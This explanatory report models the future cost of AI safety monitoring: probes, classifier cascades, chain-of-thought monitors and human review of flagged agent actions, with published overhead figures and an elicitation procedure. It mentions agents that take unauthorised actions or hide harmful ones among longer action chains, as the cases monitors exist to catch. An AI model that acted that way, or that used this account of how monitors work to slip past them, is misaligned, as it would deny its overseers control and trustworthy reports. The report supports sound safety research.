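# Forecasting the Costs of AI Safety Techniques with Expert Judgement

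## What is forecast, and why experts are asked

Forecasting the cost of an AI safety technique means estimating how much a safeguard will add to the future cost of building or running an AI system. Safeguards use computing power, money and staff time, and a developer who finds one too expensive may leave it out or apply it to only part of the system's work. Computing prices change quickly, so current costs are a poor guide to what developers will be able to afford in a few years. Few public records of these costs exist, so forecasters have to get many of the numbers for their cost models from specialists.

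Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes and runs code. A second AI model could read everything the agent does and flag suspicious actions, but this would raise running costs by 20%, and the company is willing to accept only 5%. For now, it checks one action in four. It must decide whether to design its next product around checking everything, expecting the cost to fall within two years, or to spend the money on a weaker safeguard it can already afford. A regulator drafting a rule that takes effect in two years has the same problem, since the cost may be very different by then.

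Cost matters most when a developer is free to choose its own safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a "safety budget" who picks the measures that reduce risk most per unit of cost, so a cheaper monitor leads to more safety. According to Redwood, the link between cost and safety is weaker when the developer is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or its own staff, whose idea of safety may differ from that of the technique's designers. In the United States, most developers may keep the freedom to choose for some time. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar questioned 24 US-based experts in early 2025 for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026). The panel thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years, and rated voluntary safety standards one of the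 two most promising of eleven legal and policy categories.

### The basic terms

Inference is running a trained model to compute an output from a user's input. A developer pays for training before release and for inference at every use, so a safeguard that works during inference is a recurring expense. Inference-time monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, reasoning, internal activity or outputs while it is in use. The monitor may be a second language model that checks the text the first one produces, or a probe, a small classifier that uses the first model's internal activity and so avoids running a second model.

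Overhead is the extra cost of a safety technique divided by the cost of running the system without it. If an agent costs $100 to run over a thousand tasks and the monitor costs $20, the overhead is 20%. For a monitor that checks only some outputs,

overhead = *s* × *r*,

where *s* is the share of outputs checked and *r* is the cost of checking one output divided by the cost of producing it. Coverage therefore matters as much as price. Gooen (2026), in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, points out that a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the cost of the whole system. The arithmetic helps only a developer who can tell beforehand which actions are dangerous. Gooen suggests either learning to recognise the critical tasks or redesigning the work so that they pass through a small amount of computation.

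The safety tax is everything a developer gives up to make a system safer, including speed and performance as well as compute and money. If a monitor delays every answer by two seconds, that delay is part of the tax, even though it doesn't appear on the electricity bill. Overhead is only part of the safety tax, but one reason to forecast it is that it's the easiest part to include in a model.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as numbers with stated uncertainty. For example, an expert might say that the overhead of monitoring in 2028 has a 5% chance of being below 2%, a 50% chance of being below 8% and a 95% chance of being below 30%, whereas an opinion poll might record only that the expert expects the overhead to fall. The values 2%, 8% and 30% are quantiles, meaning that the true figure has a stated probability of being below each one. The 50%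 quantile, here 8%, is the median.

### Three different costs

The question "What will monitoring cost in two years?" is ambiguous because some technical problems need investment once and others need it continually. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) calls the first kind "once-and-done". For example, after engineers found error-correcting codes, they didn't need a new solution for noisy signals each year. It calls the second kind "ongoing", as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems creates new ways to attack them and defenders have to keep investing. The paper plots the safety investment a technology needs against its level of capability. The curve flattens for a once-and-done problem and keeps rising for an ongoing one. Many real problems combine the two, needing a large investment at the start and a smaller one that continues indefinitely.

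A forecast of monitoring costs can accordingly be about any of the following:

- the fixed-technique cost, which is the cost of running one particular monitor on a stated share of outputs;
- the fixed-safety cost, which is the cost of meeting one unchanging standard, such as catching nine in ten of a set catalogue of harmful actions, by whatever technique is cheapest at the time;
- the keeping-pace cost, which is the cost of holding the remaining risk steady while the monitored systems grow stronger.

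An invented example shows how much they can diverge. The company's agent costs $100 per thousand tasks today, and a stronger successor will cost the same in two years. The cost of running any given model halves each year, which is a yearly decline factor of 2.

| Cost | What stays the same | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-technique | The monitor | $20 | $5 |
| Fixed-safety | The catalogue of harmful actions and the share caught | $20 | $2 |
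| Keeping-pace | The risk that remains | $20 | $30 |

The old monitor costs $5 after two halvings. A newer, smaller model catches the same catalogue of harmful actions for $2. But the successor agent works through longer chains of actions and has more ways to hide a harmful one, so leaving as few harmful actions undetected as before takes a monitor that costs $30, six times as much as the old one. The overheads are therefore 5%, 2% and 30%, and all three are correct. A company with a 5% limit that looked only at the fixed-technique figure of 5% would check everything with a monitor that was no longer good enough.

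Overhead also depends on the agent's cost, so it falls only if the monitor's cost falls by a larger percentage than the agent's. If the company had kept its old agent, that agent's cost would have fallen to $25, and the $5 monitor would still have added 20%.

A similar split has already appeared in the testing of models before release. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, while a thorough evaluation of what current AI can do costs millions of dollars annually. These figures do not carry over to monitoring, which is a different safeguard from evaluation. But the width of the range matters for forecasting, because forecasts that assume the low and high rates differ by a factor of 10,000 after two years.

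The keeping-pace cost will not necessarily rise. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several ways automating AI research could make oversight easier. Automated tools might check work more cheaply than people do, AI systems leave logs and written reasoning that human workers do not, and more capable systems might make fewer errors. Nobody has yet quantified the combined effect of these possibilities. Cotton-Barratt would draw such uncertainty as widely spaced contours, one for each level of tolerated risk, because when nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, tolerating slightly less risk may require a much larger investment.

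### Why ask experts at all

Forecasters generally prefer data to opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020), a survey of the field, divides forecasting methods into statistical ones, mainly the extrapolation of past trends, and judgemental ones, which include interviews, surveys and forecasting tournaments. Its best example of a successful extrapolation is computer chess. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the strongest chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997.

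There is no record of monitoring costs comparable to the thirty years of chess results on one agreed scale. Language models have monitored other language models for only a few years, so there is little data from which to fit a trend. Developers also publish what customers pay for a model, but not the share of traffic they check, the size of their monitors or the hours their staff spend on false alarms. And the techniques change before a trend can form. A curve fitted to the cost of monitors that reread whole transcripts would be of little use once developers switched to probes.

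In such conditions, other fields use structured judgement. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes quantitative risk assessment in high-stakes domains as dependent on expert elicitation for quantities that nobody can observe. The engineers who run monitors have seen bills, failed prototypes and plans for the next chips. This experience is not a data series, but it can narrow the range of a cost forecast.

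Elicitation does not create data that nobody has, and it is hard to do well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that elicitation is slow and expensive, that few people know both a risk domain and AI development, and that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from those who do. (An expert is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) The pool is probably even smaller for monitoring costs, because many of the people who have seen the figures work for developers, who have commercial reasons to keep them quiet and a stake in what regulators believe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted a panel of experts, 12 of whom completed the final round. The panel thought statistical methods were more promising overall and judgement was a useful supplement. That seems right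 here too, so where a component of the cost has a usable price history, the forecaster should extend it and save the experts' time for the rest.

### The procedure in five steps

1. Define the cost. The forecaster picks one of the three costs above and fixes the system, the share of outputs checked, the standard of detection and the date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask that a forecasting target be specific enough for anyone to tell afterwards whether the forecast came true, and "the cost of monitoring" fails that test.

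2. Model it. The forecaster breaks the overhead into cost drivers, the quantities that determine it, such as the size of the monitor or the share of outputs checked. The formula *s* × *r* is the smallest such model. A fuller one splits *r* further, adds the human review of alerts and lets each part change from year to year.

3. Elicit the unknowns. Experts give quantiles for the drivers that nobody has measured. They also answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, so that the organisers can see whose numbers deserve trust.

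4. Pool the answers. The forecaster combines the experts' probability distributions into one for each driver, then draws values at random from them many thousands of times and runs each draw through the model. The result is a distribution of overheads for every future year.

5. Compare with a threshold. The affordability threshold is the overhead at or below which the forecaster assumes that a developer adopts the technique. The crossing date is the date at which the forecast overhead falls to it.

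With the company's figures of a 20% overhead and a yearly decline factor of 2, the overhead falls to 10% after one year and 5% after two, so the crossing date for a 5% threshold is two years away. With a factor of 1.5, it is almost three and a half years away. The keeping-pace cost in the table rises from 20% to 30% over those two years, so it has no crossing date in that period.

Asking experts directly for the date would be simpler than using a model, but evidence from a neighbouring subject suggests that the two methods can give very different answers. In *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2023) put forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting contest, into a model that the research group Epoch had built to estimate when transformative AI would arrive (roughly, AI with an impact on the scale of the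 Industrial Revolution). Epoch's own inputs gave a median year of 2036. Inputs from the tournament's subject experts gave 2052, and those from its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, gave 2065. The organisers had also asked both groups directly how likely such AI was by 2070.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | Model with the group's inputs | The group's direct answer |
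|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 53% | 3.75% |

The mismatch also appears in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which repeats the exercise with Ajeya Cotra's model of when enough computing power for transformative AI becomes attainable. The forecasters' overall expectations were again later than the dates their own inputs implied. They may have distrusted the models or never worked out what their separate answers added up to, but we can't tell which from the figures. A cost study could guard against this problem with little extra work by asking for both the drivers and the crossing date, and publishing both.

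### What researchers have asked so far

Ten differently worded searches of preprint archives and the open web found no published study that collects expert estimates of the costs of safety techniques and runs them through a cost model, though each step has been done separately.

Expert elicitation of this kind is furthest along in risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate how much language models add to the danger of, for example, a cyberattack. The modellers split a scenario into parameters and pair each with an indicator of what AI systems can do. A panel then estimates how the parameter changes as the indicator rises, using a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The same experts estimate all but a few of a model's parameters, because estimating one helps with the next, and the modellers leave out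 the rest to save effort. In the companion work, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the estimates enter a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, and the modellers sample from it to get results. Replacing "probability that this stage of the attack succeeds" with "cost of checking one output" would provide most of the five steps.

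A forecast can be built around the cost of a safety technique without asking experts. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova uses trends in evaluation costs and in AI ability to simulate how long evaluators with limited resources would take to notice that a system had crossed a danger threshold. This approach requires an existing trend.

Surveys about safety measures have mostly asked whether a measure would work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate the effectiveness of 27 mitigations, assuming that the law required each one and that developers carried it out well. Respondents could call a measure not feasible, but this meant that the scientific or technical understanding was lacking, so a monitor that doubled the cost of every answer would have counted as feasible. Uuk and colleagues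 left resource constraints to later research. Their sample would also have been a weak source on costs, because only a quarter of the 303 people invited replied, and only 7.9% of respondents, about six people, came from industry.

Later surveys did not cover running costs either. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts how much progress $10 million could buy in various research areas. This concerns the cost of inventing a technique, not the cost of using it. Romanosky and colleagues asked about desirability and feasibility.

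In the largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) come closest to identifying the gap. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read one another's reasoning between rounds. Their 272 experts estimated the harm from 24 risks over five years, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are and once assuming that they make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Even with those efforts, the panel put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five of the risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel which efforts would be cost-effective or how much they would cost. They acknowledge that they did not examine mitigation costs, and propose a separate Delphi study of the effectiveness and tractability of mitigations to support cost-benefit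 decisions.

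## What monitoring costs today, and how badly it is measured

Every forecast of monitoring costs needs a starting value, and few developers have published one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published overhead figures for systems they run, and academic papers add estimates for probes and for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Relative to the monitored system's own computing, the figures range from about a hundred-millionth to roughly ten times. Much of this spread exists because some methods do far more computing than others, and the rest comes from differences in what people count.

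### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Probes run at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute to examine the model's actions, its reasoning where available, and the whole session. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and error) in which models at the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it extends the requirement to all inference with tools.

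OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads but gives no range. The 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total compute that is. A spokesperson described the cost as internal research that OpenAI will not pass on to customers, so the figure is weak evidence about monitoring a commercial product, where users ask for different things. There is also little to compare the figure with. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, notes that Anthropic's July 2026 safety roadmap mentions an effect on productivity but gives no comparable number.

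Anthropic has published overheads for a different job, screening customers' conversations. Its constitutional classifiers are language models trained from a written set of rules to recognise forbidden content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported an inference overhead of 23.7% for a pair of them, one reading the user's request and the other the answer as it appeared.

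*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds the successor in steps and compares each version's compute with the previous generation's. Replacing the pair of classifiers with one that reads request and answer together raised compute to 150% of the old level. Adding a smaller classifier in front, which passed on only about a tenth of the traffic, reduced compute to 27.8% of the old level, though part of that saving came from newer models and better pipeline engineering. Using a probe in front instead reduced compute to 3.5%.

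The 3.5% is a share of the compute that the old classifiers used, not an overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the overhead as roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. That figure seems to be converted from other data, because the month-long trial on live traffic used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Why a probe costs so much less than a second model

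A language model produces each token by passing long lists of numbers through its layers. A probe takes a list the model has already computed, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. A text monitor receives only the words, so it must run them through all its own layers.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) expresses this difference in formulas. The formulas count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. *H* is the hidden size, the length of the list of numbers at one layer of the monitored model. *L* is the number of tokens in the interaction, and *P* is the number of parameters, or learned weights, in the text monitor.

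| Monitor | How it reaches a score | Extra FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | Reads only the final token | 2*H* |
| Mean probe | Averages the lists for all tokens, then scores the average | *LH* + 2*H* |
| Rolling probe | Scores every token and takes the highest average over 16 in a row | 2*LH* + 2*L* |
| Attention probe | Scores every token and learns how much weight each deserves | 4*LH* + 5*L* |
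| Text monitor | Runs the whole text through a second model | 2*PL* |

The factor of 2 appears because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. The formulas give such different results because *P* is in the billions while *H* is in the thousands.

One example is the rolling probe on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters and a hidden size of 5,120. The average interaction was 442 tokens long, so the probe needs 2 × 442 × 5,120 + 2 × 442, or about 4.5 million FLOPs. The text monitor in the comparison, Qwen3Guard, has about 4 billion parameters and processed 425 tokens on average, so it needs 2 × 4 billion × 425, or about 3.4 trillion FLOPs, roughly 750,000 times as many.

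Dividing each number by the monitored model's compute gives the overhead. The 2*PL* rule puts that compute at roughly 2 × 32 billion × 442, or about 28 trillion FLOPs, so the overhead is about 12% for the text monitor and about 0.000016% for the probe. The text monitor and the monitored model handle nearly the same number of tokens, so *L* almost cancels out, and the overhead of a text monitor that reads everything once is close to its size divided by the monitored model's size. By the same calculation, the 7-billion-parameter monitor that Guan and colleagues also tested adds about 25%.

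Cunningham and colleagues did a similar calculation per token and found a smaller gap. In their example, a probe that reads all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a 4-billion-parameter text monitor needs 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. This probe needs more compute than one that reads a single layer, but the amount is still negligible. In their tests, accuracy fell when the probe read fewer layers.

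All of this depends on access to the monitored model's internal activity. An outside auditor, or a company that buys access to somebody else's model, usually receives only text. To use a probe, it would have to replay that text through its own model. Guan and colleagues did this in some experiments, feeding the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter model through the 32-billion-parameter one. By the size rule, replay takes about 21 times as much compute as producing the text, and they acknowledge that the probe then has no cost advantage over text monitors.

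### When a cheap monitor calls an expensive one

Probes also make mistakes that a person or another system has to check. Guan and colleagues set the rolling probe's threshold to flag 5% of safe responses, but it flagged 12.2% on new data. If each flagged response goes to the 4-billion-parameter text monitor, which has a 12% overhead, the combined system's cost on harmless traffic is 12.2% × 12%, or about 1.5% of the cost of the monitored model. That is still low, but it is about 90,000 times the cost of the probe alone.

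*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes several studies of cascades, in which a cheap classifier, such as a probe, screens everything and a more expensive one examines the doubtful cases. It reports that these cascades achieve most of a language model's performance without costing significantly more than the probe. If cost is measured in FLOPs, this can be true only if the probe escalates almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the external classifier accounts for nearly the whole cost of a probe-led cascade in Anthropic's system.

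The numbers Cunningham and colleagues published fit the formula *s* × *r* well. Suppose running the second-stage classifier on all traffic costs 1. In the version without a probe, the first-stage model is about a third of that size and runs on all traffic, so it costs 0.33. The second stage runs on 10% of the traffic and costs 0.10. The first stage therefore accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total, which matches the share they report. With a probe in front, the first stage costs almost nothing and the second stage runs on 5.5% of the traffic, for a total of 0.055. This is an eightfold saving over the version without a probe, which also matches their report. A forecaster can therefore model this kind of cascade with two main numbers, the share of traffic escalated and the cost of the second stage.

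The share escalated depends on the traffic and the developer's threshold. In a test on a fixed collection of conversations, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe-led cascade could beat the second-stage classifier at a hundredth of its cost. In the trial on live traffic, an escalation rate of 5.5% put the cost at about an eighteenth of the classifier's. A forecast based on the laboratory result would therefore have started at less than a fifth of the cost in live traffic.

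### Monitors that read an agent's reasoning

A monitor can use more compute than the agent it watches. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied ways to predict when an agent is about to take an unauthorised action. Its probe used about 10⁻⁸ of the agent's compute. A language model that read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out before acting, used about 10⁹ times as much compute as the probe. Together, these figures imply that the language model used around ten times the agent's compute. Both are rounded to a power of ten, so the true multiple could easily be three or thirty.

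A monitor can become expensive if it rereads the whole transcript after every turn. Suppose an agent takes 20 turns and writes 500 tokens in each, for a total of 10,000. A monitor of the same size would read 500 tokens after the first turn, 1,000 after the second and 10,000 after the last, or 105,000 altogether. If a token costs the same to read as to write, the overhead is 1,050%. If the monitor stores its earlier computations and reads only the new tokens (caching), the overhead drops to 100%. With caching and a monitor a tenth of the size, it is 10%. An expert asked for "the cost of a chain-of-thought monitor" could honestly give any of these three figures.

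The tiny figure for the probe also needs care, because it covers only reading the agent's internal activity. When the probe raises its first alarm, the system of Fayyazi and colleagues makes the agent write the turn again while nudging its internal activity towards a permitted action. Later alarms go to an approver. Rewriting even one turn in a thousand would use about 10⁻³ of the agent's compute, 100,000 times as much as the probe. In one version, the approver is a model that passes unclear cases to a person, who sees so many of the requests (a quarter) that the probe's compute hardly matters.

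### Carrying an overhead to a larger model

Developers rarely publish an overhead for the model a forecaster cares about, so people extrapolate from the figures they have. One informal estimate for Claude Opus 4 started from an overhead of about 20% for the constitutional classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The list price of Opus 4 was five times that of Sonnet. If running costs follow list prices and the classifiers stay the same size, the overhead on Opus is 20% ÷ 5 = 4%. The estimate also included a figure of 10%, in case Opus actually costs only about twice as much to run.

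Anthropic's later figures allow a rough test. The successor system uses 3.5% of the previous generation's compute and adds roughly 1% overhead on Opus 4.0 traffic. The table shows the successor's expected overhead on Opus under different assumptions, starting from the published 23.7%.

| Assumed cost of running Opus, relative to Sonnet | Old classifiers on Opus | Successor on Opus |
|---|---|---|
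| 5 times, as list prices suggest | 4.7% | 0.17% |
| 2 times | 11.9% | 0.41% |
| The same | 23.7% | 0.83% |

Only the last row comes close to Anthropic's 1%. Dividing that 1% by 3.5% gives about 29% for the old classifiers on Opus, seven times the price-based estimate. Even if "roughly 1%" were 0.5% rounded up, the result would be 14%.

The price-based figure fails the only check available, but that check cannot show what Opus costs to run, or that it costs no more than Sonnet. The "previous generation" in the 2026 paper may not be the system that added 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points, whereas the baseline that Cunningham and colleagues used refused only 0.073% of queries in total. If the systems differ that much in refusals, they may also differ in cost. The traffic matters too, because a classifier costs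 more relative to the model when requests are long and answers are short than when the reverse is true. There was little reason to expect the price-based figure to pass, since a list price includes a profit margin that may differ between models, and a seller can change the price without any change in the computing behind it.

### What the percentages leave out

Set side by side, the published figures turn out to be fractions of quite different things.

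| Source | What it counts | Relative to | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probes and automated investigators | The internal inference they monitor | about 20% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Two text classifiers | Inference without them | 23.7% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A probe, plus a classifier on 5.5% of traffic | The previous classifiers | 3.5% |
| Anthropic | The same system | Inference on Opus 4.0 traffic | about 1% |
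| Guan and colleagues | A 4-billion-parameter text monitor | A rolling probe | about 750,000 times |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | A probe on an agent | The agent's compute | about 10⁻⁸ |

A forecaster should start with the value from the row that matches the system and give it a wide range. The 20% figure is usable for staged monitoring of internal agents and the 1% figure for screening conversations about a few dangerous subjects, but their average fits neither case.

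The choice of unmonitored baseline is also open to dispute. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a smaller model given more time to reason can match a larger one on low effort and be easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute the monitorability tax. If a developer switches from a $100 agent to an equally capable $115 agent that reasons more openly, then adds a monitor that costs 20% as much as the new agent, the monitor costs $23 and the total is $138. The overhead is 20% relative to the new agent but 38% relative to the $100 agent that the developer would otherwise have used.

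Counting FLOPs has its own problems. The 2*PL* rule leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of the context, so it understates the compute needed to read a long agent transcript. The same number of FLOPs can also take different amounts of machine time. A model writes one token at a time but can read many at once, which uses the hardware more efficiently, so a FLOP count may overstate the cost of a monitor that mostly reads. FLOP counts also barely reflect savings in memory, such as when Cunningham and colleagues run their probe with a type of running average that stores a single number, because the version they used in training would have needed a buffer of recent scores.

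The cost of monitoring also depends on how quickly the monitor must respond, so two monitors with the same 20% compute overhead can cost very different amounts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. A monitor with that much time can process work in large batches and run when machines are idle. A classifier that has to stop a forbidden answer mid-sentence must run immediately, so its owner needs to keep enough hardware free for peak demand.

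Sharma and colleagues treat delay as a separate requirement from inference overhead, and they also want the answer to keep appearing word by word. In Guan and colleagues' blocking experiments, by contrast, the system withheld each response until it was complete and the monitor had scored it.

Wrong refusals use almost no compute, but they may still be what a developer minds most. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals per million queries. If each one did as much commercial damage as the cost of running ten queries, they would add 3.8 points to an overhead of 23.7%. The newer system refuses 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, so its refusals would add at most half a point on the same assumption. Nobody has published a figure for the actual damage per refusal, which surely differs between a free chatbot and a hospital's software.

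None of the published overheads includes staff time. When OpenAI's system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within half an hour that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A hypothetical developer might spend $10,000 a day on monitored inference and $2,000 a day on the monitor. If four alerts a day each took three people half an hour at $150 an hour per person, staff time would add $900 and raise the overhead from 20% to 29%. A pause would cost more, because expensive machines would stand idle. OpenAI separately mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its research systems, but has not quantified them.

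Development costs are missing too. Cunningham and colleagues had people spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat their final system before relying on it. A probe reads the internal activity of the one model it was trained on, so a developer has to retrain and retest it for each new release, whereas a text monitor can be reused from one model to the next. The cost of this work may be trivial when spread over billions of queries, but for a small company with a few thousand users, it could exceed the cost of running the monitor.

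Forecasters can't reliably predict monitoring costs from today's bills alone. A typical invoice for inference lists tokens and a price per token, and that price combines electricity, chips, buildings and profit, which can change at different rates. Suppose a $20 monitoring bill is $4 for energy and $16 for hardware and other infrastructure. If infrastructure costs halve, the bill falls to $12. If the split were instead $16 for energy and $4 for infrastructure, the bill would fall only to $18, even though today's invoice would look the same.

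Regulation has not produced better records of monitoring costs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the compute thresholds in European, American and British instruments and found that all of them concern training and none attaches an obligation to inference. These thresholds may require a developer to tell a regulator how much compute went into a model, but not how much it spends on running or monitoring the model. Forecasters therefore have to ask experts to estimate today's monitoring overhead as well as how it is likely to change.

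## The cost model: from components to a date

The formula *s* × *r* is too coarse for forecasting. The term *r*, the cost of checking one output relative to the cost of producing it, can combine the costs of a probe, a second model and a person's time. These costs change at different rates, so a model that forecasts a date has to treat them separately.

The natural way to split them is by stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces checking in stages to 2001 research on detecting objects in images. It also describes monitoring designs that combine weaker and stronger models with human oversight, the most expensive stage.

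### The overhead of staged monitoring

Suppose a cheap check reads everything an agent does, a stronger monitor examines whatever the cheap check flags, and a person reviews what the stronger monitor can't clear. Then

*r* = *a* + *p* × *b* + *q* × *h*,

where

- *a* is the cost of the cheap check relative to the inference it checks;
- *p* is the share of the agent's work that goes on to the stronger monitor;
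- *b* is the cost of the stronger monitor relative to the inference it examines;
- *q* is the share of the work that goes to a person;
- *h* is the cost of that person's review relative to the inference reviewed.

If the system covers all the agent's work, *s* is 1 and *r* is the overhead.

In an invented example, an agent takes a million actions at 5 cents each, for a total of $50,000. The values are *a* = 0.001, *p* = 0.02, *b* = 5, *q* = 0.0001 and *h* = 500.

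| Stage | Actions checked | Cost per check | Bill | Share of the agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 1,000,000 | $0.00005 | $50 | 0.1% |
| Stronger monitor | 20,000 | $0.25 | $5,000 | 10% |
| Human review | 100 | $25 | $2,500 | 5% |
| Total | | | $7,550 | 15.1% |

The stronger monitor costs five times as much as the action it examines because it rereads the session and reasons at length before judging it. A human review costs $25, which is ten minutes at $150 an hour. That is 500 times the cost of the action, so reviewing one action in ten thousand adds 5% to the cost of the whole system.

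The closest published formula covers only the first two terms. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) calculates the cost of a two-stage classifier as the cost of the first stage plus *f* times the cost of the second, where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. It then divides the total by the cost of the monitored model. Because Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential, the paper uses illustrative ones: 0.1% for a simple probe (the value of *a* in the example) and 0.6% to 25% for separate classifiers of increasing size.

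*StepShield* (2026), a study of how soon monitors catch misbehaving agents, applies the same formula in dollars. The first stage of its system is a set of fixed text-matching rules, which the paper treats as free, and the second is a language model that costs $0.0003 per step. The rules send 25.8% of steps to the model, so the system costs 74.2% less than sending every step. Neither calculation includes the cost of the people who handle the alerts.

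In the invented example, doubling *a* raises the overhead by 0.1 percentage points, whereas doubling *p* or *b* raises it by 10 points and doubling *q* or *h* raises it by 5. An hour spent refining the estimate of the probe's cost would barely change the forecast, so experts should probably spend their time on the other four quantities.

### Where the shares come from

In *StepShield*'s data, *p* depends little on how often agents misbehave. When the share of rogue agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed on rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%, because most of the doubtful cases came from ordinary work. Forecasters therefore mainly need to predict how often a cheap check will flag ordinary work as doubtful.

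The developer also has some control over *p*. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a classifier that escalates every case whose score lies within a chosen margin of its threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates everything from 0 to 0.30. The wider margin costs more and misses fewer harmful cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) uses a share fixed in advance, escalating the cases whose scores are closest to the probe's median. In that system *p* is known, but how much harm gets through is uncertain. It is therefore better to ask experts what share developers would have to escalate to catch nine in ten of a stated set of harmful actions than to ask only what share they will escalate.

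A forecaster can avoid ambiguity by defining *p* as a share of inference cost, so that a long session counts for more than a short one. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, Google's probe for Gemini passes about 8% of traffic to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair beats Flash alone at roughly 2% of the cost. If an average escalated case costs as much to check as any other, the formula gives at least 8%. The difference could arise because the escalated cases are only a quarter of the average length, or because the traffic and cost figures come from different settings of the probe.

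The share of actions that reaches a person, *q*, depends on both earlier stages. In the example, the stronger monitor receives 2% of actions and passes on one in 200 of those, so *q* is 0.0001. If it were worse at dismissing false alarms and passed on one in 50, *q* would be 0.0004, human review would cost 20% and the overhead would be 30.1%, with no change in the price of computing.

A second stage is worse at dismissing false alarms when it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Agentic Security* (2026), which analyses the use of language models to probe computer systems for weaknesses, shows that the false-alarm rates of two stages multiply if their errors are independent. Two stages that each flag 1% of harmless cases would then together flag one in 10,000. The paper warns that this independence disappears when both stages use models from the same family with different prompts. There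 is some evidence that a probe and a text classifier make a better pair. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of such a pair on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. That comparison used attacks, but the human workload depends mainly on harmless traffic.

### Deriving the crossing date

For now, assume that the agent's cost per action stays at 5 cents. This could happen if the developer keeps replacing the agent with a stronger one at the same price. Assume too that the compute part of the overhead, 0.101, falls by a factor *k* each year and that the human part, 0.05, stays the same. After *t* years,

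overhead = 0.101 / *k*ᵗ + 0.05.

To find when the overhead reaches a 10% threshold, set the right-hand side equal to 0.10 and subtract 0.05 from both sides. This gives 0.101 / *k*ᵗ = 0.05, so *k*ᵗ = 2.02. Taking logarithms,

*t* = ln(2.02) / ln(*k*).

The crossing date is about 1.0 year away if *k* is 2 and about 3.9 years away if *k* is 1.2. For any threshold *T* between the human part and today's overhead, the formula is *t* = ln(0.101 / (*T* − 0.05)) / ln(*k*).

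| Affordability threshold | Years to cross if *k* = 2 | Years to cross if *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.9 |
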